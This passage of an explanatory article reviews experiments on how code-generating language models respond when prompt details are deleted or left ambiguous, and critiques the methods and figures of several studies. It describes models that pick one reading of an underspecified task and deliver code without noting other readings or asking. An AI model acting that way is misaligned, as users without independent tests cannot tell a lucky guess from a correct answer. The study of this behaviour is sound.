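# Over-robustness to missing prompt detail in code-generating language models

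## What does it mean for a coding model to be too robust?

A code-generating language model takes a description of a programming task, usually in plain English, and returns source code. Programmers use these models in editors and chat windows, and increasingly as agents that work through a whole codebase. They want the models to be robust, so that a misspelt word or a missing bracket in the description doesn't make the code wrong.

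A coding model is over-robust when it gives the same confident answer despite a loss or change in the prompt that should have changed the answer or led the model to ask a question. In July 2025, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) reported that three then-current models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still passed the tests in 85% of cases when 90% of the prompt was removed. Whether that is a strength or a fault depends on what passing the tests shows, which depends on how the tests work.

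### How tests grade a program

An evaluator gives the model a task description, often with a *signature*, the line of code that names the function and lists its inputs and their types. The model returns a program, which the evaluator runs on a set of inputs. The task counts as solved only if every output matches the expected one. In most benchmarks, the model is not given these tests.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that comparing the text of generated code with a reference solution marks down correct code that looks different, since many different programs do the same job. In their data, incorrect programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. Running the code removes that problem, but the resulting grade covers only the program's behaviour on the tested inputs and doesn't show how the model arrived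 at the program.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of tasks for which the model's single attempt passes all tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n programs per task, counting the c that pass, and averaging this quantity over the tasks:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n. A pass@1 of 85% can therefore mean that the model solves the same 85% of the tasks every time, that it solves every task 85% of the time, or something in between.

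Experiments on missing detail repeatedly use five collections of tasks. One is HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released. It contains 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a signature, a short description inside the function, and 7.7 tests on average. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced another, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), which has 974 tasks, typically one sentence long, with three tests each. The paper's prompts included the three tests below the sentence, so a model could infer part of the requirement from them.

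LeetCode is a website where programmers practise for job interviews. *LeetCodeDataset* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,869 LeetCode problems, with an average of more than 100 tests each. A language model wrote the test inputs, and running the *canonical solution*, the standard program for the task, produced the expected outputs. Ismailov and Asanova took their 50 problems from this set. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems from LeetCode and two similar sites and records the date of each, so that an evaluator can use only problems newer than a model's training data.

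*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the whole codebase, and has to edit the code so that failing tests pass without breaking the others. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand, was 80.9% (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

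### What a description leaves open

A task description is *underspecified* when two or more programs with different behaviour would satisfy it. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) give each description d a set of feasible interpretations, I(d) = {P₁, P₂, …}, which includes P*, the program the user wants. If the programs in the set behave differently, d does not determine which of them is P*. One of their examples is an MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and strings. This could mean the largest whole number, the largest number of any kind, or the last string in dictionary order. The benchmark's tests expect the largest whole number, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time they asked. They call this failure detrimental semantic collapse.

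By this definition, nearly every description is underspecified. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives ordinary examples: a request for the volume of a sphere does not specify how to handle a negative radius, and a request for the n-th term of a series does not specify whether n starts at zero or one. A description that answered all such questions would already be the program. A gap therefore matters only when the programs that fit the description differ in some way the user cares about.

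Austin and colleagues told contributors to their benchmark to write descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking anything. They still received "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle," which doesn't specify whether to count unit squares or squares of every size. They edited and pruned the collection by hand to produce a cleaner set of 426 tasks. On the 100 tasks that appear in both versions, their 2021 model solved 63% in the original version and 79% in the edited one.

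### An illustration: LeetCode 434

Problem 434 on LeetCode is an easy one. The model gets a string s and must return the number of segments in it, and LeetCode supplies the definition: "A segment is defined to be a contiguous sequence of non-space characters." Two examples follow. "Hello, my name is John" has five segments and "Hello" has one. A list of constraints adds that the string may be empty and that the only space character in it is the ordinary space. The Python signature, with the class that LeetCode wraps around it, is:

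```
class Solution:
    def countSegments(self, s: str) -> int:
```

The standard answer is to split the string at spaces and count the non-empty pieces, as Doocs' *434. Number of Segments in a String* describes.

Ismailov and Asanova removed the examples and constraints from their problems before they began deleting words, which leaves 24 words for this problem. Deleting nine-tenths of those leaves two. If the two were "given" and "of" (a pair invented for illustration, not taken from an experiment), the prompt would effectively be just the signature.

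A reader can still infer a lot from the prompt. The function takes a string and returns a whole number, which is a count of things called segments. That rules out almost every program one could write. The class name "Solution" also points to LeetCode, and anyone who has practised there may remember the problem. A hint that points to a known task without stating what the task requires is an *identifying cue*.

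The definition of a segment is gone, though, and it was doing real work. A function with nearly the same name exists in a commercial programming toolkit: Embarcadero's *EMS.Services.IEMSEndPointSegmentsService.CountSegments* takes a string, returns an integer, and counts the segments of a URL. Someone working with comma-separated records might have a third meaning in mind. Here is what each reading gives on LeetCode's two examples, taking URL segments to be the parts between slashes:

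| What counts as a segment | "Hello" | "Hello, my name is John" |
|---|---|---|
| A run of non-space characters | 1 | 5 |
| A piece between commas | 1 | 2 |
| A part of a URL, split at slashes | 1 | 1 |

Only the second example distinguishes between the readings. Removing the definition also leaves smaller questions open. For instance, the function name does not show that two spaces in a row should count as one gap, as the definition did. Even the 24-word version did not specify whether a tab counts as a space, and only the deleted constraint made that question irrelevant.

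### Recover, pick or ask

A model given the stripped prompt can do one of three things. It can recover the intended task, because the remaining text, perhaps together with programming convention, favours one reading. It can pick a reading and write the code without indicating that others were possible, or it can ask what a segment is.

Suppose the model writes a program that splits at spaces, and it passes the tests. The model may have recovered the task, or it may have picked one reading and been lucky. Tests cannot distinguish these cases because the program is the same in both, and more tests would only confirm that it behaves like the canonical solution. One would have to vary the prompt to find out whether the model had grounds for its answer.

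An unlucky pick is easier to catch, but only if the test suite contains an input for which the readings require different outputs. All three programs in the table would pass a suite made up of strings like "Hello". Models often write suites like this. Mitsui had three language models write 600 test suites for 40 tasks, each with one question deliberately left open, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that distinguished the two competing answers. Professional benchmarks can also miss errors. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong programs may get through theirs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* lists several flaws in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, including tests that incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken in some way.

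Tests can also fail code that follows a sensible reading of the task. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 18.8% of them, the tests checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. In another 35.5%, they required specific implementation details. One task required a function named get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the description. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, these rates do not apply to the whole benchmark. A hidden test suite reflects one reading of the task, so when the description allows several, passing means the code matches that one.

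Asking a question scores lowest under this system because a question is not a program and fails every test. A guess with even a one-in-ten chance of being right has a higher expected score. Ismailov and Asanova's prompts required Python code in reply, which they list as a limitation because a model with very little to go on might otherwise have asked or declined. Their experiment can show how often a model's code agrees with the original task, but not how often the model would have asked.

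The problem is worse outside a benchmark, because the user typically has no hidden test suite to check the code against. Richter and Papadakis point out that if a model gives the same interpretation every time it is sampled, a user without an independent check can't tell whether that interpretation is correct.

### Which tolerance is worth having

Tolerance is not a problem when the errors in a prompt leave the set of feasible programs unchanged. One HumanEval problem, which asks for a number to be inserted between neighbouring elements of a list, misspells "delimiter" as "delimeter" in both the description and the signature, and nobody would want a model to stop and query it. Repetition and untidy spacing are similarly harmless.

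Removing a requirement may enlarge that set. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of change systematically and shows the contrast using the same HumanEval problem. One version adds typing errors. Another cuts the phrase "between every two consecutive elements", so the description only asks for the number to be inserted into the list, without specifying where. But the prompt still contains a worked example in which [1, 2, 3] with the number 4 becomes [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], which makes the intended positions almost certain. Whether a deletion leaves a gap depends on what else is in the prompt, so the number of deleted words is a poor measure of how much meaning is lost.

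The word "over-robustness" has an older and stricter sense that fits some prompt changes better than others. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm et al., 2023) defined it for neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph. In an adversarial example, a small change to the input flips the prediction even though the true class stays the same. In an over-robust example, the change alters the true class but the prediction stays the same. This definition fits a prompt in which someone has replaced "max" with "min", because a different program is now correct and the old one is wrong. It fits deletion less well. When words are deleted from LeetCode 434, splitting at spaces is still among the programs that fit the prompt, so the old answer has less support but is not wrong.

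An earlier experiment on question answering comes closer to that situation. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted words from questions as long as the model's answer stayed the same. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The reading-comprehension model still gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered shortened questions, their accuracy score fell from about 81 to 32 out of 100. This comparison justifies calling the model's behaviour pathological. If people had answered the shortened questions just as well, it would have been sensible to conclude that the deleted words were redundant.

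A model that still passes the tests after part of its prompt is deleted isn't necessarily at fault. The remaining words or the signature may be enough to work out the intended task, as a good programmer would. The model is at fault when the remaining prompt fits several programs, the user would care which one they got, and the model delivers one without indicating that there were others. For example, given only the signature of LeetCode 434, a model might write a program that counts the segments separated by spaces. That program solves LeetCode 434, but a user who sent the same signature to count URL segments would get 1 for every valid address, because URLs contain no spaces.

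## What happened when most of the prompt was deleted?

The 85% figure comes from an experiment in which Ismailov and Asanova shortened the descriptions of 50 LeetCode problems step by step and had models write a program at every step. The pass rate hardly changed as long as the function kept its descriptive name, but dropped to about 65% when they replaced the name with a neutral word. Both findings probably hold for the models they tested. How much of the description was gone by the end is much less certain, because their accounts of the method and the results are inconsistent with each other.

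### The set-up

Ismailov and Asanova drew the problems at random from Xia and colleagues' collection. They removed the examples and constraints so that later edits could not contradict them, leaving the prose description of the task and any code snippets in it.

Every prompt began by telling the model that it was an expert Python programmer and would generate a correct program. The description came next, followed by an instruction to put the solution in a code block and the starter code, which is the class line and signature that LeetCode supplies. Only the description got shorter, over ten steps. Each step removed more words from the previous step's text and left punctuation and code alone.

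They ran the whole series twice, once with the original function name and once with the name *masked*, meaning that they replaced it with the word "solved" wherever it occurred. For LeetCode 434, the problem about counting segments, the masked starter code would be:

```
class Solution:
    def solved(self, s: str) -> int:
```

The model wrote one program per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in the output. Each program then had to pass the tests for the unaltered problem. Ismailov and Asanova describe these as LeetCode's own reference tests, but Xia and colleagues generated them, so the weaknesses of that test set apply here too.

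The paper also covers two other kinds of edit, swapping a pivotal word and replacing a common noun with jargon. In those series, a pass on the original tests suggests that the model ignored the change. A pass after a deletion is weaker evidence of this, because the canonical solution still fits the shortened description. The paper seems inconsistent about how to interpret such passes, calling the result "over-robustness" in the abstract and "genuine robustness to severe underspecification" when discussing the individual steps.

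### With the name and without it

Before any deletion, the models failed to solve 8–15% of the problems on average, so a pass rate of 85% is close to the most one could expect. With the name intact, every model's pass rate stayed at or above 80% at all ten steps, roughly where it had started. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 2 to 4 percentage points around the third and fourth steps, but that is one or two more problems solved out of 50, which the randomness of a single attempt could easily produce.

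The experiment started from prompts that already lacked examples and constraints, so it can't measure any harm from removing them. But the starting pass rate was 85–92% even without worked examples, which means that most of these problems were easy for the models to solve from the prose alone.

With the name masked, the pass rate declined slowly at first. It fell by 1 to 4 points at each of the first seven steps, and none of these losses was statistically significant compared with the step before. Ismailov and Asanova take this as a sign of resilience, but the seven losses add up to between 7 and 28 points, and comparing each step only with the one before would miss such a steady decline. The pass rate dropped steeply later, once at least 80% of the words had been removed.

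They also compared how much text was missing from the prompts behind passing and failing programs. The prompts behind failing programs had lost more text on average, by about 0.3 standard deviations (a Cohen's d of 0.30, conventionally a small effect).

Difficulty mattered more. Pass rates stayed high for easy and medium problems but fell sharply for hard problems in the deletion series. About 24% of the source collection is hard, so a random sample of 50 should contain about 12 hard problems. A low pass rate on those 12 can have little effect on the average. For example, if the hard problems passed only 53% of the time and the other 38 passed 95% of the time, the overall rate would still be 85%.

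Some of that gap may be unrelated to deletion, because models solve fewer hard problems even with the full text. Xia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model than those in the deletion series, solved 87% of easy and 23% of hard LeetCode problems published after July 2024. Isolating the effect of deletion would require comparing each hard problem's pass rate before and after.

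### How much text was left?

In their methods section, Ismailov and Asanova write that they deleted 10% of the *remaining* tokens at each step (tokens are the words or word fragments that a program splits text into). On Ismailov and Asanova's abstract page, the rule is 10% of the words per step, which most people would read as a tenth of the original. The two rules lead to very different prompts. If each step removes a tenth of what remains, the share left after ten steps is

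0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about 65% of the text has gone. Reaching 90% would take 22 steps. If each step removes a tenth of the original, 90% has gone after nine steps and the tenth deletes whatever is left. For the 24-word description of LeetCode 434, the difference looks like this:

| Step | Words left, deleting a tenth of the remainder | Words left, deleting a tenth of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
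| 5 | 14 (59%) | 12 (50%) |
| 8 | 10 (43%) | 5 (20%) |
| 9 | 9 (39%) | 2 (10%) |
| 10 | 8 (35%) | 0 (0%) |

A reader given nine of the 24 words has a fair chance of seeing "segments" or "non-space", but the chance is small with only two words.

The results fit the second rule better. Ismailov and Asanova describe a collapse after 80% of the words had been deleted, a point their stated method would not reach until the sixteenth step. The sudden drop in the masked curve also fits the second rule better, since one would expect it if the last steps removed the last few words. Under the stated method, the deletions shrink from 10% of the original text at the first step to less than 4% at the tenth, so one would expect the curve to flatten towards the end.

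The researchers may instead have deleted a tenth of the remaining words at each step but labelled the steps 10%, 20%, 30% and so on. The prompts labelled "90% deleted" would then still have contained 39% of their words, and the masked pass rate would have collapsed with that much text still there. In that case, the models tolerated the loss of about 60% of the description, which is still a lot but much less surprising.

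Ismailov and Asanova list a public dataset, level8/leetp, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If it contains the altered prompts, counting the words at each step would answer the question.

Under either rule, "90% of the prompt" overstates the loss, because the percentages apply only to the description. The deletion left the starter code and the frame around it intact, along with any code inside the description, which can convey much of the meaning. For example, one problem in the collection gives a list of numbers in arithmetic progression with one value missing and asks for that value. Its description contains the expression "arr[i+1] - arr[i]" and its function is called missingNumber. If the deletion script recognised that expression as code, the model would still have had a strong hint about the task even with every ordinary word deleted.

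### What the 85% describes

The 85% applies to only three of the paper's six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), although anyone who reads only the abstract would assume it covers all six. Each of the three wrote 1,098 programs for the deletion series, two short of the 1,100 that 50 problems, eleven versions of the text and two name settings would require. Together they wrote 3,294 of the paper's 11,853 programs. To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the other three models (o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 with its "thinking" mode on) only on the masked prompts with swapped words or jargon. These are the models that reason at length before they answer, so the experiment can't show whether such reasoning makes a model more cautious about a stripped prompt.

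It is also unclear which prompts the 85% refers to. In the introduction, it is the average for the unmasked deletion series, which would include the early steps, when most of the text was still there. In the abstract and conclusion, it is the pass rate after 90% of the text had been deleted. This makes little difference for the unmasked prompts. No model fell below 80% on them at any step, so the final pass rate was at worst about five points below 85%.

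The 65% for masked prompts is harder to interpret. Ismailov and Asanova present it as the median after 90% deletion. At that point, a model working on LeetCode 434 would have had two words of description and a function called "solved" that turns a string into a whole number. Many LeetCode problems have a signature like that. It's hard to see how models could identify about two-thirds of the tasks from so little, even allowing for problems with more distinctive inputs. More likely, the 65% covers the whole series, or the prompts contained more text than 90% deletion would leave. If it covers the whole series, the pass rate after the collapse was well below 65%.

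Ismailov and Asanova's 20% agreement rate also looks wrong. They counted how often the three models all passed or all failed on a prompt, which happened in 81% of cases with the name intact and 67% with it masked. When they required the same verdict on both versions, the rate fell to 20%, which they attribute to the models' dependence on names. Suppose the average pass rates were 85% with the name and 65% without it. The separate agreement rates would then imply that all three models passed in at least 72% of the unmasked cases and at least 43% of the masked ones. Even if success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, the pooled rate would be about a third or higher. The true rate should be higher still, because models should tend to pass easy problems in both versions. The 20% is therefore poor evidence about the models until someone recalculates it.

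The sample is also small. The authors acknowledge that its fifty problems are less than 2% of the collection, and each problem accounts for two percentage points of a pass rate. For a single model at a single step, the 95% confidence interval around a pass rate of 85% runs from about 73% to 92%. Testing three models on eleven versions of the text produced 3,294 programs, but all of them were written for the same fifty problems, so they narrow this range less than one might expect from the total.

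The evidence that masking lowers scores is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentages. Ismailov and Asanova report a drop of 15 to 21 points in one place and 10 to 21 in another. A 20-point drop on 50 problems is a net loss of ten problems. If ten problems went from pass to fail and none went the other way, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 times.

### What the models could see, and what they could not do

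Masking removed only the function name from the starter code, which Ismailov and Asanova list among their limitations. The class name "Solution" and the names and types of the inputs were still there, so the 20-point drop measures the effect of removing one identifying cue while others remained.

The models in this series also never received the starter code alone, unless that was all the tenth step happened to leave. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) tested that condition in *More Than a Score*. They kept the signatures of the 164 HumanEval problems but replaced the descriptions with texts of varying length, or with nothing. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight model much weaker than the three in the deletion series, passed 28% of the problems with no description. It passed 80% with a 50-word summary and 86% with a 100-word one, about the same as with the original prompt. On 60 parallel-computing tasks,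 where the signatures also gave the input types, it passed 48% without a description.

So a signature alone can be enough for a sizeable minority of tasks, and a short summary can replace a long description. But summarising a text loses much less useful information than deleting parts of it, because the summariser keeps the important words. Zi and colleagues' results make the tolerance Ismailov and Asanova report easier to believe at moderate levels of deletion. They don't show that a stronger model could reach 80% on LeetCode problems from the signature alone, which is what the unmasked result would amount to if the tenth step left no description.

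Because the prompt demanded code, the models also had no chance to ask questions. An earlier experiment shows how much this can matter. Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, removed a random run of consecutive words from each HumanEval problem and told ChatGPT 3.5 that it could either write code or ask clarifying questions. When it asked, a second language model answered, and ChatGPT then wrote the code. They ran each setting five times:

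| Share of words removed | Cases in which the model asked | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 1.8% | 49.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 41.1% |
| 90% | 54.1% | 44.8% |

With half of the words deleted, ChatGPT 3.5 almost never asked questions. With 90% deleted, it asked 54% of the time, and its code passed slightly more tests than with half deleted, probably because the answers restored some of the missing information. Wu and Fard considered 54% a poor result because the model still wrote code straight away in the other 46% of cases. For the deletion experiment, this means that an instruction to return code can hide a tendency to ask questions, even in a model from 2023.

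### Has anyone repeated it?

The 85% result covers only three models from the first half of 2025, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. The closest independent test, *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025), came out two months before that experiment. It damaged 20 old LeetCode problems by deleting random words, adding typing errors or cutting off the end of the text. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini.

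Averaged over the three kinds of damage, the pass rate was only 5% below its starting level when 30% of the text was damaged. It had fallen by half when about 70% was damaged, and the models still solved a few tasks at the highest setting. All five models wrote the right program for the problem "Reverse Integer" from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The experimenters also showed damaged problems to four researchers with strong coding skills, who judged that they couldn't solve any with more than 50% of the text damaged. Ismailov and Asanova had no human comparison of this kind.

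The prompts that Sendyka and colleagues print contain no signature, so they are closer to the masked prompts than the unmasked ones, and the decline is similarly slow at first and steep later. This partly supports the masked result, although the two experiments differ in several ways. Sendyka and colleagues graded each program on two or three tests, while Xia and colleagues' suites average more than a hundred. The models Sendyka and colleagues tested also solved only 50–66% of the old problems when the prompts were undamaged. These models tolerated damage far less on 20 problems published in March 2025, after their release, so memory may explain some of their tolerance on the old problems.

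Two 2026 papers, one by Akli and colleagues and the other titled *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, damaged descriptions in ways other than deleting them step by step. The models in the second paper include Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three from the deletion series, and the newer GPT-5-mini. Both models lost nearly 10% of their correct answers when the descriptions were underspecified, and the loss reached 15% for some combinations of model and benchmark. Sonnet 4 had lost almost nothing in the deletion series when the function name was kept.

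## Why do other experiments find that one missing requirement breaks the code?

The losses from a single missing requirement are consistent with the deletion result, because which information is removed matters more than how much. Deleting a detail tends to break the code when the tests check it, the rest of the prompt doesn't repeat it, and the model can't fill it in from convention or memory.

### Incomplete versions of short tasks

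In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP tasks to make them ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. Five reviewers checked the rewrites, and the team corrected by hand any that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw. They tested seven models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, and a small and a large version of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5.

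Their headline figure, a 20–40% drop in pass@1, combines all three flaws. Incomplete descriptions alone lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by between 12.8 points (CodeLlama-7B) and 28.7 points (GPT-4), with an average of 22. On MBPP, the drop ranged from 12.3 to 28.2 points and averaged 18. Contradictory descriptions lowered pass@1 on HumanEval by 34 to 78 points, but some of them require a different output from the original task. One requires the length of a string to be returned as text, so a program that followed it would fail the original tests.

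The incomplete versions differ a lot in what they lack. An MBPP task that asked for the n smallest items in a dataset became "Write a function to get items from a dataset," which no longer describes the task. A HumanEval task became "Concatenate list of strings into a single string," which still contains the whole requirement but omits the function name, signature and examples. A model can then write a correct program that the tests can't call, because it has a different name or takes its inputs in a different form.

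This probably accounts for part of the loss on MBPP. Among the six open-weight models, the share of programs that ran without an error fell by 13 to 18 points, which is most of their drop in pass@1. Of the 3,114 errors that Larbi and colleagues catalogued across all kinds of description, 2,573 were TypeErrors, which Python raises when, for example, a function receives the wrong number or kind of inputs. On HumanEval, more of the failing programs ran but gave wrong answers. GPT-4's share of such programs rose from 24% to 54%. The figures for incomplete descriptions therefore include the effect of missing interfaces, and probably overstate the effect of missing requirements.

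### Removing one requirement at a time

Akli and colleagues made smaller edits and compared short prompts with long ones, using HumanEval and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5-mini to produce up to three altered versions of each prompt and kept the tests the same. One version lacked a single requirement, such as a bound or a sorting rule. Another used vaguer words and less informative names, and the third contained typing and formatting errors.

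Ten models attempted every version: eight open-weight models with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters, plus GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The average changes in pass@1, in percentage points, were:

| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Stronger models' scores did not reliably fall less when a requirement was missing. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 96% of the original HumanEval tasks, and each dropped 9.7 points. CodeLlama-7B, the weakest model on HumanEval, dropped only 7.9 points, although it had solved far fewer of the original tasks and so had less room to fall.

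*Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a companion paper by the same team, also tests MBPP, where removing a requirement lowered scores by 5.1 to 10.8 points. Many MBPP descriptions were already incomplete, so the edit could not make them worse. Claude Sonnet 4 passed only 53% of the unedited tasks. The team ran a defect detector on 197 original MBPP descriptions. It flagged 33, and three researchers confirmed that 24 of those were underspecified.

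The average loss on LiveCodeBench is near zero partly because weak models solved few of the original problems. StarCoder2-15B solved 6.8% of them, so it could not have dropped by 11.8 points. GPT-5-mini solved 52.5% and fell by 4 points, the largest loss among the ten models. As a share of the original score, the average loss was still larger on HumanEval, at about 16% compared with 4% on LiveCodeBench.

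Some of the deletions were also imperfect. A separate model judged that 89% of those in HumanEval and 85% of those in LiveCodeBench removed exactly one requirement. These rates are too similar to explain the gap between the benchmarks. The model rated only 61% of the LiveCodeBench versions as something a developer might plausibly write, which limits what the edited prompts can show about real ones.

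### Requirements that appear more than once

Akli and colleagues attribute the gap to redundancy. HumanEval descriptions average only 231 characters, while a LiveCodeBench prompt has a full description, constraints, input and output formats, and several worked examples. If one of these parts loses a requirement, another may still imply it.

One of their LiveCodeBench problems shows how this can work. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The edit deleted the words "distinct positive". Read literally, the edited task has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum arbitrarily small. But the prompt still includes an example, where the answer for n = 5 and k = 4 is 18, or 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. Using 1 five times would give 5, and allowing zero but keeping the integers distinct would give 14. A model can therefore recover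 both missing words by checking its interpretation against the example.

The team also measured *attention*, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its input. On HumanEval, 60–86% of the attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30–50% went to the input and output formats and the examples, which the deletions usually left intact.

This fits the redundancy account but is weak evidence for it. The measurement covers only the last layer and the last token of the prompt, averaged over all attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights). A high weight there doesn't show that the information affected the program. Longer sections also have more tokens to receive attention. The measurements come from the original prompts, so they can't show whether a model relied more on the examples once a requirement was missing.

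LiveCodeBench problems are also harder than HumanEval's and less likely to have appeared in models' training data. Many HumanEval prompts also contain examples, as the one about inserting a number between list elements does, so examples alone don't distinguish the two benchmarks. A direct test would remove a requirement from every part of a LiveCodeBench prompt that implies it, or add a second statement of a requirement to a HumanEval prompt before deleting the first. Akli and colleagues did neither, so redundancy remains a plausible explanation, but no one has separated its effect from those of the other differences.

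### Can deleting a requirement improve the code?

An average change near zero can mean that nothing changed or that gains and losses cancelled out. Akli and colleagues counted gains and losses separately. After deletions on HumanEval, the models went from failing to passing 20 times for every 100 times they went from passing to failing. On LiveCodeBench, they did so 89 times for every 100. With vaguer wording, the figures were 40 on HumanEval and 99 on LiveCodeBench.

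These ratios depend heavily on how many tasks a model failed on the original prompts. The models initially solved an average of 73% of HumanEval but only 24% of LiveCodeBench, so LiveCodeBench had far more failures to repair. On HumanEval, deleting a requirement repaired about 11% of the failed tasks and broke about 20% of the solved ones. On LiveCodeBench, it repaired about 4% of the failed tasks and broke about 15% of the solved ones. Gains and losses balance on LiveCodeBench largely because the models had already failed most of its tasks.

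Akli and colleagues nevertheless argue that some requirements mislead models. They cite 47 cases in which changing a LiveCodeBench task's prompt improved the results of at least two models and worsened none. The wording was vaguer in 33 of these cases, and a requirement was missing in the other 14. To find out why results improved, they examined individual repairs by hand, but these came from one model per edit and not specifically from the 47 cases.

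For deleted requirements, they studied 54 repairs by Claude Sonnet 4. In 21 of them, the original algorithm was already correct, but the program read its input in the wrong format. They think a line in the constraints had led the model to write LeetCode-style input code, which didn't match the tests' format. In 19 others, they think the constraint had suggested an unsuitable algorithm, and in nine, that it had pushed the model towards a faster but faulty method. For vaguer wording, they studied 52 repairs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The most common explanations, with 14 cases each, were that new variable names stopped the model from retrieving a memorised wrong solution and that more general terms led it to a standard algorithm.

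Their main example is a problem about cities joined by roads, with only one route between any two cities. The program has to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city. A traveller must use every road twice, except those on the longest route between two cities, which they need to use only once. If T is the total length of the roads and D is the length of that longest route, the answer is

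2T − D

Given the full prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route. For example, suppose three roads of lengths 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city, which matches the figures for the problem's sample input. Twice the total length is 18 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the correct answer is 18 − 7 = 11. The model's program subtracted 4 and returned 14.

The edit deleted the line that limited each road's length to between 1 and 10⁹. The model then wrote a program that found the longest route correctly and passed. Akli and colleagues suggest that the large bound, together with the note "Beware overflow" in the sample, had led the model to take a shortcut. But a limit on road lengths has no obvious connection with confusing a road and a route, and the edit didn't remove the overflow note. One failed program and one successful one aren't enough to show that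 the bound caused the mistake.

### How much of this is noise?

Akli and colleagues generated one program per prompt at temperature 0 and assumed that a second run would give the same result. That assumption isn't safe for models that run on a company's servers. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports 6 to 11 different programs per experiment from Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0, although all of them were correct. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

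Even a model that always repeats itself may pass one version of a hard problem and fail another for no interesting reason, since any change to the prompt can tip a borderline case. The typing and formatting errors provide a rough control for this, because they were not meant to remove any information. Here are the changes on LiveCodeBench, added up over the ten models:

| Edit | Fail to pass | Pass to fail |
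|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | 294 | 387 |
| Vaguer words and names | 411 | 429 |
| Typing and formatting errors | 296 | 338 |

The paper doesn't list the last row separately. The row comes from subtracting the other two edits from the totals in the paper's table of test coverage, and its net loss of 42 matches the reported drop of 0.4 points for formatting errors. If the row is right, typing errors repaired as many programs as deleting a requirement did, so there is no sign that deletion itself improves code on LiveCodeBench. Most of the repairs probably happened just because the prompt changed, although the manual analysis attributed only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 54 repairs to chance variation.

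Akli and colleagues guarded against chance mainly by looking for tasks that improved in several models, but such tasks can also arise by chance. If each model's repairs had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, about 31 tasks would have improved in two or more models after a deletion. The actual number was 27. For vaguer wording, about 58 would be expected by chance, and they found 69. The best hint of a real effect is that 15 tasks improved in at least three models with vaguer wording, compared with about six expected by chance. Even this could be because the same problems are borderline for many models.

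One of the losses is harder to attribute to chance. After a deletion, GPT-5-mini broke 105 LiveCodeBench programs and repaired 65. (The table lists the model as GPT-4o-mini, but the counts match GPT-5-mini's scores.) If breaks and repairs were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Redundant prompts may therefore protect capable models less than the average suggests.

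The researchers call the study exploratory and say it generates hypotheses rather than confirming them. They also acknowledge that small individual changes may reflect variation in the output. Their advice to be careful with over-specified prompts needs stronger evidence. A better test would compare the prompt without the supposedly misleading line, with that line put back, and with a harmless line of the same length in its place, running each version many times.

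### Function names and wording

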